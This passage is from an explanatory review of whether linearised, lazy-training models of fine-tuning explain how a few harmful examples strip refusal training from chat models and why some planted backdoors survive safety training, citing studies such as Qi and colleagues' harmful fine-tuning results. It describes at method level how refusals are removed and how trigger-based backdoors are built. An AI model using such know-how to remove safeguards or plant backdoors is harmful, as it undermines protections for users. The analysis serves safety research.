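# Does a small-perturbation model of fine-tuning explain why a few examples remove safety training?

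## What are refusal training, backdoors and lazy fine-tuning?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by pretraining the model on an enormous body of text, then adjust them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set. Some fine-tuning is for safety, and much of this safety training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. In 2023 researchers found that a little more fine-tuning, sometimes on only a handful of examples, could undo this training. In 2024 other researchers planted hidden behaviours in models and found that some of them persisted through long safety training. One proposed explanation for why refusals are so easily removed is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network's output changes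 almost linearly with them. It is much less clear whether the same idea can explain the hidden behaviours.

### From logits to refusals and backdoors

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The system picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

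The relative probabilities of two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits. If, after a harmful request, the token "Sorry" has a logit 3 points above that of "Sure", then "Sorry" is e³, or about 20, times as likely. A 6-point shift toward "Sure" makes "Sure" about 20 times as likely instead. A moderate change in the logits can therefore flip what the model does. When people call fine-tuning linear, they usually mean that the logits change linearly, not the probabilities.

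Most fine-tuning uses one or both of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning takes prompts with written answers and raises the probability of each token in those answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and training then makes the language model more likely to produce those of its own answers that the second model scores highly. Some variants drop the second model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

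Researchers disagree about how many of the network's weights these methods change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the weights across seven algorithms and ten models. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar figure and reports that supervised fine-tuning changes 85% to 95%. But *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of the weights changed in every fine-tuned variant of Qwen3-14B, including those trained with reinforcement learning. Number formats may explain part of the disagreement. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) found that 77% to 98% of the weights never changed in a first round of supervised runs, because the weights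 were stored in a 16-bit format that rounded small updates away. With 32-bit storage, practically all of them changed. The share of unchanged weights is therefore a poor guide to what training did.

Refusal training is the part of safety training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It uses the methods just described, with examples where the right answer is a refusal and comparisons where the refusal is rated higher. If it goes well, the model still answers ordinary questions.

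A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a model might turn abusive when a prompt contains an odd string of characters and otherwise answer normally. To build a backdoor, a developer trains the model to produce the unwanted behaviour on prompts with the trigger and normal behaviour on prompts without it. Tests that never include the trigger will usually miss the backdoor. Attackers can use backdoors, but safety researchers also implant them to test whether later training removes them.

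### Where lazy training comes from

The small-perturbation idea began in the theory of very wide networks. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) studied what happens to training as the width of every hidden layer goes to infinity. They focused on a quantity now known as the tangent kernel, which determines how much training on one input changes the output on another. In an ordinary network, the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. They proved that in the infinite-width limit, it no longer depends on those weights and stays constant throughout training. This makes training much easier to analyse. With a squared-error loss, for example, the outputs follow a linear differential equation. Each hidden unit changes less as the layers widen, but there are so many units that their combined changes still matter.

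It was natural to conclude that width was the cause. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that the cause was scale, and that great width merely tends to bring the right scale with it. Their starting point is the linearised model, the first-order Taylor expansion of the network's outputs in its weights, taken around the starting weights w₀:

f(w₀ + Δ) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀)·Δ

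Here Δ is the change in the weights and ∇f(w₀) is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each weight. Any smooth network behaves much like its linearised model for the first few training steps. Training is lazy, or in the lazy regime, when this remains true until training stops.

Suppose a network's output starts at zero and is then multiplied by a large number α. To change the output by one unit, the weights now need to move only about 1/α as far as before. The linear term in the expansion contributes α × 1/α, which is 1. The next term, which carries the curvature, contributes about α × 1/α², which is 1/α. At α = 1,000, the curvature term is smaller by a factor of a thousand. The argument doesn't depend on the network's width, or even on the model being a neural network. For the squared-error loss, Chizat and colleagues' criterion is that training is lazy if the distance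 from the starting output to the target, times the curvature, is small compared with the square of the gradient. This makes the idea attractive for fine-tuning, because a pretrained model often nearly does the task already, so its distance to the target is small.

Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, reaches the same conclusion by analyzing network width. A wide network that trains stably has one free setting left, which controls how much its hidden representations change. The network is lazy at the low end of this setting, and at the high end it keeps learning new representations however wide it gets.

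Lazy training doesn't explain why deep networks trained from scratch are good at recognising images. Chizat and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, both normally and lazily, with α at ten million. Lazy training lowered the accuracy of a widened ResNet, a common type of image network, from 91.0% to 56.7%, and that of another network, VGG-11, from 89.7% to 61.7%. Methods that learn no representation do better, at 82% to 84%.

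Those networks started from random weights, though. A pretrained language model has already learned its representations, so the failure on images does not necessarily carry over. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, extended the theory to pretrained starting weights. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, used a similar extension to study why a few passes over the data are enough. Both papers give conditions under which fine-tuning would be lazy, but whether real models meet those conditions has to be measured.

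### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Calling fine-tuning "a small change" can mean that the weights move little, that the outputs change linearly with the weights, that the features stay fixed, or that the update has low rank. People discussing safety training often switch between these meanings and treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

**The weights often move little.** Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight pretrained models with their publicly released instruction-following versions. The average change ranged from 0.6% of the size of the original weights for Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 15.6% for Llama-3.2-1B. But the size of a change alone is a poor guide to its effect. When Altaf added random noise of the same size as the real post-training update to a model's weights, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,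 could drop from 60% to 5%. The real update had evidently moved the weights in a direction that did not cause this damage.

Whether a weight change counts as small also depends on how it is measured. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) points out that a gradient update can be tiny in every entry and still be large in its strongest direction, because its entries reinforce one another while those of a random matrix mostly cancel. For a square matrix with n rows, this makes the update about √n times larger in that direction than a random matrix with entries of the same size, or about 64 times larger at a width of 4,096.

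**The outputs change linearly with the weights.** For a smooth network, this is approximately true if the weights change little enough, with the limit depending on the curvature. For example, if an output equals 1000w² and w starts at 0, the gradient is zero, so the linearised model predicts no change. But increasing w to 0.1 raises the output by 10.

Real fine-tuning shows a milder version of the same thing. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, penalised a small language model, RoBERTa-base, for moving away from its starting weights while it learned to classify film reviews. A strong penalty brought the model closer to its linearised counterpart, but less movement did not always mean a closer match. With a very weak penalty, the weights moved 1.59 units and the outputs differed from the linear ones by 3.40. With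 no penalty, the weights moved 2.52 units, but the outputs differed by only 2.79.

**The features stay fixed.** A feature is something the network computes from its input that later computation can use, such as an internal signal that a question concerns explosives. In a fixed-feature model, training only reweights existing features and creates no new ones. The simplest example is a network with every layer frozen except the last. Its logits are exactly linear in the trained weights however far those weights move, so neither linearity nor fixed features requires the weights to change only slightly. The linearised model is also a fixed-feature model, and its features are the gradients of the logits at the starting weights. But a fixed-feature model need not be linear in its weights. For example, a model that multiplies a fixed feature by w² creates no new features, but its output is not linear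 in w.

Malladi and colleagues tested linearity and fixed features separately on RoBERTa-base. On MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning with 64 examples per label passed the fixed-feature test on all five random draws of training data but never passed the linearity test. This difference is partly due to the tests. If the gradients stayed constant, linearity would follow by calculus, but the fixed-feature test only required that the tangent kernel not change too drastically, and the team chose both pass marks by hand. Still, the result suggests that a roughly stable kernel isn't proof of linear behaviour.

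Researchers also disagree somewhat about how strictly to take "fixed". *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues for narrowing the common claim that networks in the lazy limit learn no features, partly because the kernel can fit quite complicated functions.

**The update has low rank.** The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts, so a low-rank update changes the weights in only a few directions. An analyst may find that an update has low rank, or the training method may impose it. The usual method that imposes it is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* to reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of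 the 16.8 million trained in full fine-tuning.

A low-rank matrix can still be large. For example, a matrix whose only non-zero entry is one million has rank one. Low rank also doesn't make a network linear in its weights, and LoRA adds a nonlinearity of its own. Because LoRA multiplies B by A, even a network that was perfectly linear in W would not be linear in the entries of A and B together.

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* that full fine-tuning produces updates with 10 to 100 times the rank of typical LoRA settings, so LoRA's popularity is not evidence that unrestricted fine-tuning finds low-rank solutions by itself. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) also describes strong new directions, called "intruder dimensions", that appear in the weights after LoRA but not after full fine-tuning. Altaf's measurements help explain why people can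 disagree about whether the same update is low-rank. In a supervised fine-tune of Qwen2.5-0.5B, 97% of the possible directions counted as active, close to the 99.6% for pure noise, but the strongest direction carried 4.2% of the update's energy (the sum of its squared entries), against 0.6% for noise. "Low rank" describes only the update's few strong directions, not its very long tail of weaker ones.

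### Two facts for one theory

Developers create both refusals and backdoors by fine-tuning a pretrained network to respond in a particular way to a particular kind of input. Yet fine-tuning on a few examples of compliance can remove refusals, while some backdoors remain after much longer safety training.

A theory of fine-tuning should explain both why refusal training is easy to remove and why some backdoors are not. The refusals alone would be easy to explain. Refusal training might move the weights only a short distance, so a little more training moves them back. But planting a backdoor is also fine-tuning, so if the short distance were the whole explanation, backdoors should be just as easy to remove.

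Fine-tuning that removes refusals trains on the kind of request that triggers them, whereas safety training usually omits a backdoor's trigger because developers do not know it. A lazy-regime model allows for this difference, since it predicts that training on one input changes the output on another only as far as the gradients at the two inputs overlap. A durable backdoor therefore does not refute the lazy-regime model. A backdoor would be much harder to explain if it survived training whose gradients overlapped with its own enough to erase it under the linear prediction.

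## What does the linear model predict, and does it hold for language models?

If fine-tuning is lazy, a short formula describes how training on one prompt changes the model's behaviour on any other. The formula makes the idea of overlapping gradients exact and gives testable predictions about refusals. Whether language model fine-tuning is lazy is a separate question, and much of the direct evidence comes from a small model that classifies sentences.

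### One training step

Let z(x) be the model's logits for an input x, one for each token in its vocabulary, and let p(x) be the corresponding probabilities. Let J(x) be the gradient of the logits with respect to the weights, a table with a row for each token and a column for each weight. Suppose we train the model on one example, an input x′ and the token y that should follow it. Harmful fine-tuning trains the model further on examples in which it complies with harmful requests, so x′ might be a harmful request and y the word "Sure".

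Supervised fine-tuning normally minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y(x′), where p_y(x′) is the probability of the target token. Differentiating this loss with respect to the logits gives p(x′) − e_y, where e_y is a list with a 1 at the target token and 0 everywhere else. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is J(x′)ᵀ(p(x′) − e_y). A step of gradient descent moves the weights against this gradient, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η:

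Δw = η J(x′)ᵀ(e_y − p(x′))

To first order, the logits at another input x then change by J(x)Δw, which is

Δz(x) ≈ η K(x, x′)(e_y − p(x′)), where K(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ

K is the tangent kernel, the inner product of the output gradients at the two inputs.

The factor e_y − p(x′) measures how far the model's prediction is from the target. If the target is "Sure" and the model gives it a probability of 1.5% and "Sorry" the other 98.5%, the entries are 0.985 for "Sure" and −0.985 for "Sorry". Once "Sure" reaches 95%, the entries shrink to 0.05 and −0.05, and a training step has about one-twentieth the effect.

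The kernel K determines how a training update that changes the logits at x′ also changes the logits at x. It is large when the same weights affect both outputs in similar ways, and close to zero when the two gradients are nearly orthogonal. Strictly, K is a table for each pair of inputs, because raising the logit of one token at x′ can change the logit of a different token at x. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each table has about a billion entries, so researchers usually work with summaries.

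Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use the same formula with one more factor in front:

Δ log p(x) ≈ −η A(x) K(x, x′) G(x′, y)

Here G is p(x′) − e_y, the same prediction error with its sign reversed. The extra factor A(x) converts changes in the logits into changes in the log-probabilities by subtracting the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each token's change. The subtraction is needed because raising all the logits equally doesn't change the probabilities. Since A subtracts the same number for every token, it cancels in any comparison between two tokens. This is convenient for studying refusals, where the comparison that matters is between "Sorry" and "Sure".

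The same decomposition applies to training on preferred and rejected answers, but the prediction error then includes a term that makes the rejected answer less likely. Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method of this kind, can make even the preferred answers less likely if training runs for too long.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) shows that the formula's error per step shrinks with the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate cuts that error to about a quarter, so the accumulated error halves even with twice as many steps. With small steps, the formula is accurate for any smooth network, lazy or not, as long as the kernel is recomputed at every step. Saying that a network is in the lazy regime is a much stronger claim, because it means the kernel from before training remains good enough until the end.

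### How far a change spreads

The refusal margin is the log of the ratio between the probability of starting a refusal and the probability of starting to comply. Suppose for simplicity that the model can begin its answer only with "Sorry" or "Sure". The margin is then the difference between two logits, and the table K reduces to a single number k(x, x′), the inner product of the margin's gradients at the two prompts. One step of training toward "Sure" at x′ lowers the margin at x by

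η × (probability of "Sorry" at x′) × k(x, x′)

Training on x′ lowers the margin at another prompt x by a fixed fraction of the fall at x′. This fraction is the relative kernel overlap, k(x, x′)/k(x′, x′). It doesn't depend on the learning rate or the probability of "Sorry" at x′, because both scale the change in margin equally at every prompt. If the kernel stays fixed, the same fraction holds after any number of steps on x′.

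For example, suppose several prompts start with a margin of 4.18, so the model complies with each 1.5% of the time, and training lowers the trained prompt's margin by 6.

| Relative overlap with the trained prompt | Margin after training | Chance of complying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the trained prompt) | −1.82 | 86% |
| 0.8 | −0.62 | 65% |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 36% |
| 0.4 | 1.78 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 2.98 | 5% |
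| 0.05 | 3.88 | 2% |

The margins fall in proportion to the overlap, but the chance of complying rises unevenly. Raising the overlap from 0.05 to 0.2 adds only 3 percentage points, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 29. An experimenter who counted only compliant answers might conclude that fine-tuning had affected some prompts and not others, even though the margins changed smoothly with the overlap.

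The same thing happens over time. Suppose that each training step lowers the trained prompt's margin by an amount equal to the model's probability of refusing. Starting from 1.5%, compliance then rises to 4%, 10%, 21%, 37%, 52% and 64% over six steps. The margin falls most in the first steps, when the behaviour has hardly changed. A sudden collapse of refusals, such as the one researchers have measured over six training steps, is therefore not in itself evidence of anything nonlinear in the weights.

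Relative overlap depends on the size of the gradients as well as the angle between them, so it can be greater than 1 and isn't a percentage of shared meaning. When it is greater than 1, the model's behavior changes more on an untrained prompt than on the trained one. It can also be negative, in which case training toward compliance on one prompt would strengthen refusal on the other.

### Predictions that experiments can check

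Applied to safety training, the linearised model makes five predictions:

1. Examples have large effects when their targets were improbable. A compliant answer to a request that the model almost always refuses is a very improbable target, so a few such examples should move the margin a long way. Repeating them should have less and less effect.

2. Changes transfer to untrained prompts in proportion to kernel overlap. If researchers measure the overlaps before training on a single prompt and then plot the drop in margin against them, the points should lie on a straight line through zero. With several training prompts, the predicted drop is the sum of their separate contributions.

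3. Opposite examples cancel when a developer mixes them. At first, refusal examples do almost nothing, because the model already refuses and the prediction error is tiny. They start to push back once the margin has fallen. If nine examples in ten teach refusal, one teaches compliance, and all overlap equally, the pushes balance when the model refuses 90% of the time.

4. The gradients at the starting weights are enough to forecast the damage. A developer could estimate how much each example in a dataset would lower the refusal margin before training on any of them, which is the idea behind some gradient-based methods of data selection.

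5. Inputs with small overlap hardly change. Training on ordinary prompts should leave a backdoor in place if its trigger gives the prompt a very different gradient.

Proportional transfer is a much stricter test of laziness than the large effect of improbable targets, because it fails if the kernel changes substantially during training. The large effect of improbable targets comes from the cross-entropy loss and would appear under plain gradient descent in almost any smooth network.

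Suppose some harmless examples had no overlap with harmful requests at the start, but training on them still removed the model's refusals. A first-order effect, which the starting gradients alone predict, could not explain this. The cause would have to be a second-order effect, which arises because the gradient changes during training. If refusals disappeared after training on examples with high overlap, the result would be less informative, because it would be consistent with the linearised model but also with many other models of fine-tuning.

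### Does the kernel stay stable?

Ren's own analysis assumes only that the relative influence of one example on others is roughly stable. For example, the inputs it affects most early in training should still be the ones it affects most later. This is weaker than assuming a constant kernel, because relative influence would also stay the same if every entry of the kernel doubled.

Ren checked the assumption on a network learning to recognise handwritten digits. Learning a "4" made the network more likely to read a "9" as a "4", but hardly affected its answer for a "0". After about 30 messy passes through the data, the overall size of the kernel still changed a lot, but the ranking of which digits affected which stayed relatively stable. The kernel from partway through training would therefore have predicted the order of later changes fairly well, though the starting kernel would have been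 a poor guide to their size. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland validated the same weaker assumption for the fine-tuning of language models.

The formula must be extended for language models because an answer is a sequence of tokens. During supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token after seeing the correct ones before it, so an answer of 200 tokens works like 200 training examples at once. For each token, Ren treats the prompt and the preceding part of the answer as the input, then adds up the tokens' contributions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies models that refuse too much, avoids this complexity by applying the formula only to the first token of the answer.

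Ren fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 prompts from datasets of human preferences. For 500 of those prompts, Ren tracked the log-probabilities of many other possible answers during training. Rephrasings of the trained answer first became more likely and then less likely. Answers with scrambled words became less likely throughout. Good answers from the test set typically became more likely for longer than unrelated English sentences did before falling.

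This is roughly what we would expect if training raises similar answers through the kernel, while the trained answer's growing probability lowers that of all other answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the kernel changed, because the softmax can produce the rise and fall even when every logit changes linearly. Ren judged similarity by criteria such as meaning and the number of edits between two texts, so the results support the direction of transfer much more strongly than the claim that it is proportional to overlap.

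Ren tracked the probability that a model would respond to one training prompt with the answer to another, and found that it kept rising during fine-tuning. Ren attributes the rise to two effects. Training on the prompt with its own answer makes the mismatched answer more likely, and so does training on the mismatched answer with the prompt it belongs to. A way of answering can therefore spread to questions it doesn't fit. If compliant openings spread in the same way, a model could stop refusing harmful requests on unrelated subjects at the same time.

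The influence of one sample on another may not be stable over longer training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* reports that it can rise, fall and even change sign as a network passes through distinct stages of learning. The paper finds this in a toy model and, at the level of tokens, in language models. A forecast based on starting gradients would fail if the sign changed, because an example that initially protected refusals could later erode them. But fine-tuning is usually short and may not pass through any such stage.

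### Few-shot classification: close to linear on some tasks

Malladi and colleagues tested laziness much more directly, using 14 classification tasks and RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in blanks in a text instead of continuing it. They turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank problem. For example, they added "It was [blank]." to a film review and compared the logits of "great" and "terrible". For each task, they drew five training sets with 16 examples per label and five with 64.

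The team first tested whether a kernel method could solve the tasks. They computed the gradients at the pretrained weights, kept them fixed, and looked for the best classifier that uses only those gradients. They counted a task as solved if this classifier reached at least 90% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning, which it did consistently on 12 of the 14 tasks. The results below use 64 examples per label and fine-tuning by plain gradient descent.

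| Task | Fine-tuning accuracy | Kernel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Subjective or objective sentences (Subj) | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| News topics (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| The same question on another dataset (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
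| Types of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Matching accuracy is weak evidence about how fine-tuning works, since two methods can be equally accurate but work differently. Malladi and colleagues therefore also applied their tests of linearity and fixed features, and eight tasks consistently passed. On AG News the kernel method worked well, but fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser did not behave like a kernel method. The team suggests that the most accurate runs used a learning rate too large for lazy training, so whether training on a task is lazy can depend on the learning rate.

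The prompt also made a large difference. On six tasks, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points when the researchers trained a separate classifier on top of the network, but by only about 3 points when they used a fill-in-the-blank prompt. The tasks without kernel behaviour tended to have awkward prompts. The TREC prompt was little more than a colon, and the MNLI and SNLI prompts put the word "Maybe" between two sentences, which often made the result ungrammatical.

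This fits the team's theorem, which says that fine-tuning becomes lazy in very wide networks if pretraining has already nearly solved the task. A good prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, so the weights need to change only slightly. But this doesn't fully explain the results. The kernel did poorly on MNLI and SNLI, even though the pretrained model was already much better than chance on both. It did reasonably well on QNLI and RTE, where the pretrained model was close to chance, although RTE, like MNLI and SNLI, tests whether one sentence follows from another. Malladi and colleagues describe this as a deeper mystery about such tasks.

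The test for linearity was also lenient, because the linearised model needed to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning. That might be adequate for explaining why a classifier improves, but it would be poor for forecasting refusals. In the example above, a forecast that captured only half of the 6-point drop would put the trained prompt's margin at 1.18 instead of −1.82, and would therefore predict 24% compliance instead of the true 86%.

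Malladi and colleagues also proved that LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to a low-rank update, has nearly the same tangent kernel as full fine-tuning when the rank is high enough. This is because LoRA's starting matrices act as a random projection of the full gradients, and a random projection into enough dimensions roughly preserves inner products. Refusal damage should therefore spread to the same prompts with either method, but this follows only if training is lazy.

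### Adding a penalty to keep training linear

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues penalised movement away from the starting weights in order to keep fine-tuning close to linear. For a penalty of strength λ on the squared distance moved, they proved two bounds, both for the squared-error loss. Let E be the model's starting error on the training data, L the fastest rate at which its outputs can change with the weights, and t the training time. The distance that the weights move is at most

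2LE(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

Without a penalty, this limit becomes 2LEt and grows for as long as training continues. With a penalty, it never exceeds 2LE/λ. The second bound concerns the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and those of the linearised model. If C is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, the gap is at most

2L²E(4CE/λ + 1)(t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

The bound is tighter when the model starts closer to its target and when its outputs curve less, much as in the general theory of lazy training. As λ approaches zero, the bound becomes 4L²CE²t². Without a penalty, the gap it allows grows with the square of the training time, and the bound holds only while the weights stay in a region where L and C are valid.

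As the penalty gets stronger, the curvature term vanishes, but the bound approaches 2L²Et rather than zero. This is because the linearised model in the proof trains without the penalty, so it moves away from the real network when the penalty holds that network almost still. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that ever stronger penalties make the two models identical, and 2L²Et may be too loose to be of much use for long training runs.

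The team fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA, cross-entropy loss and AdamW, a variant of Adam. On film reviews, the strongest penalty reduced the distance the weights moved by 88% compared with no penalty, but reduced the output gap by only 39%. On CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, it reduced the distance by 71% and the gap by 28%, from 1.47 to 1.06. It also lowered CoLA accuracy from 79.7% to 74.6%. Moderate penalties lowered accuracy only slightly, but left most of the gap.

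It is hard to judge from those numbers whether the remaining gap is large. The KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, helps a little. For film reviews, the divergence between the fine-tuned model and its linearised version was 0.54 without a penalty and 0.32 with the strongest one. If these are averages per review in natural logarithms, 0.54 is slightly more than the divergence of 0.49 between 95% confidence in a label and a coin toss. The linearised model would then miss much of what fine-tuning did. The paper's title, *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, is stronger than this evidence supports.

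The starting kernel was still useful for forecasting how hard a task would be. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used only 32 training examples to compute its condition number, which compares the directions in which the kernel responds most and least to training. When they trained the same two layers on four datasets, the datasets with higher condition numbers ended with higher losses. The relationship did not hold when they changed which kinds of weights they trained. On CoLA, for example, one such change cut the condition number from 11,618 to 2,320 but left accuracy almost the same, at 73.2% and 73.3%. Forecasting how hard a task will be is also much easier than forecasting how training on it will affect refusals.

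### From classifiers to chatbots

Researchers often assume the linear approximation when they design new methods. Zheng and Proutiere (2026), in *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, adopt it for pretrained language models and cite Malladi and colleagues as part of the empirical support. But they warn that in highly nonlinear models, even small differences in the weights can lead to large differences between the losses of LoRA and full fine-tuning. These statements are compatible because a linear approximation can work well along one path through weight space and badly along another of the same length. Evidence from RoBERTa therefore may not carry over to a chatbot being trained to comply with harmful requests.

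The bounds of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues apply to squared error, where training can reach its target and stop. Cross-entropy has no such stopping point. However likely "Sure" becomes, a larger logit would lower the loss a little more, so the weights of a linearised model keep drifting. The drift slows as the prediction error shrinks, and a run of only a few steps may end long before the drift matters. Over thousands of steps on a small dataset, the lazy-training assumption that the weights barely move becomes harder to defend.

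The update formula describes plain gradient descent, but developers usually fine-tune with Adam or AdamW, which rescale each weight's step using the recent history of its gradients. Early in training, Adam behaves roughly as if it used only the sign of each gradient entry. Malladi and colleagues derived a kernel for this case, the inner product of one input's gradient with the signs of the other's. This kernel isn't symmetric, so training on prompt A can affect prompt B more than training on B affects A. The sign approximation breaks down late in training, and they cite Littwin and Yang's finding that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large.

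Using only the signs also weakens the prediction that improbable targets cause large updates. If the model trains on one example at a time, a target with a probability of 1.5% produces a step of the same size as one with a probability of 95%. In a batch, improbable targets still contribute most to the summed gradient, so they largely determine its signs, which set the direction of the update but not its size.

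Malladi and colleagues measured the choice of one word from a short list, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured two-way classification. A chatbot writes hundreds of tokens, and each one depends on the ones before it. The formula can forecast how fine-tuning changes the probability of a particular text, but it doesn't directly forecast what the model will write, because a small error in the probability of an early token can change the rest of the answer. This matters less for predicting whether an answer begins with a refusal than for predicting whether it ends up being harmful.

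The theorem of Malladi and colleagues assumes that the model has nearly solved the task before fine-tuning begins, so that its prediction error is close to zero. In harmful fine-tuning, the error starts near its maximum of 1. For example, a model that complies 1.5% of the time has a prediction error of 0.985 on the first token. Read literally, the theorem therefore doesn't apply to harmful fine-tuning.

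Removing safety training could still be a small perturbation. The pretrained model could already write a fluent answer to the request, and safety training may only have made it less likely to start one. A change of 6 in the logits raises the probability of compliance from 1.5% to 86%, but it might still be small compared with the curvature. Laziness depends on that comparison, not on how much the behaviour changes. The experiments on RoBERTa don't settle whether fine-tuning is lazy when it removes refusals. That would require measurements on models trained to refuse.

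## How few examples remove refusals?

Most later work on fragile refusals starts from the measurements that Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models that had already been through extensive safety training. One was Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune without access to the weights. Both models are now old, but researchers still use the experiment's design.

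To test a model, the team gave it 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

### Ten harmful examples

For harmful fine-tuning, the team paired harmful requests with compliant answers. The requests came from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and none of them appeared in the test. The team trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 examples for five passes.

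| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Ten examples cost less than 20 cents on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On Llama-2 they took only five gradient steps.

The linearised model predicts roughly this pattern for improbable targets, with a large effect at first and a diminishing one after that. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the last 90 examples raised the rate by 3 percentage points. But plain gradient descent on almost any smooth network would show the same pattern (see the previous section). In the Llama-2 runs, more examples also meant more steps (5, 25 and 50), so the longer training could have caused the rise from 50% to 80%, rather than the extra examples.

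The damage spread to requests that the models had never seen in training, so the gradients for different harmful requests probably overlap a great deal. It is impossible to tell from these numbers whether the damage spread in proportion to the overlap. The models always picked their most probable next token during the test, so if a request's refusal margin fell from 6 to 0.1, the response would still start with a refusal, as it would if the margin had not moved. The rate therefore mostly measures how many margins crossed zero. It also misses feeble attempts to comply, since only the most harmful answers score 5.

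Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples did little damage to its other abilities. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation graded out of 10, fell from 8.00 to 7.46.

### Tens of thousands of harmless ones

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on three benign datasets, with a single pass through each. After the team removed examples related to safety, Alpaca had about 50,000 instructions with answers written by an older OpenAI model. Dolly has about 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks. LLaVA-Instruct has 80,000 pairs of images and instructions, and the team used it only on Llama-2, with an image encoder attached.

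| Dataset | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0%, 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset comes with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

Thousands of harmless examples did much less damage than ten harmful ones. In the linearised model, this may be because each harmless example overlaps only slightly with harmful requests, or because its target was already probable, so training on it changed the model little. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) offers some support for the second explanation, since it found the most damage from harmless questions that the model was initially inclined to refuse.

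Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the most vulnerable categories of request, for both models and every dataset. A simpler explanation than overlap with the training data is that these four started with smaller refusal margins, so the same fall in margin pushed more of their requests below zero. Qi and colleagues suspect that the original safety training covered some categories better than others, which would leave some with smaller margins. If overlap were all that mattered, we might expect different datasets to weaken different categories.

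GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell with longer training on Alpaca, from 31.8% after one pass through the data to 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. Qi and colleagues think that overfitting made the model worse at answering in general, including at answering harmful requests. If so, the rate could have fallen without refusals coming back.

### When small steps stop being small

The team repeated the Alpaca run on Llama-2 with different batch sizes (the number of examples averaged in each step) and two learning rates, one 2.5 times the other. The table gives the harmfulness rates after one pass.

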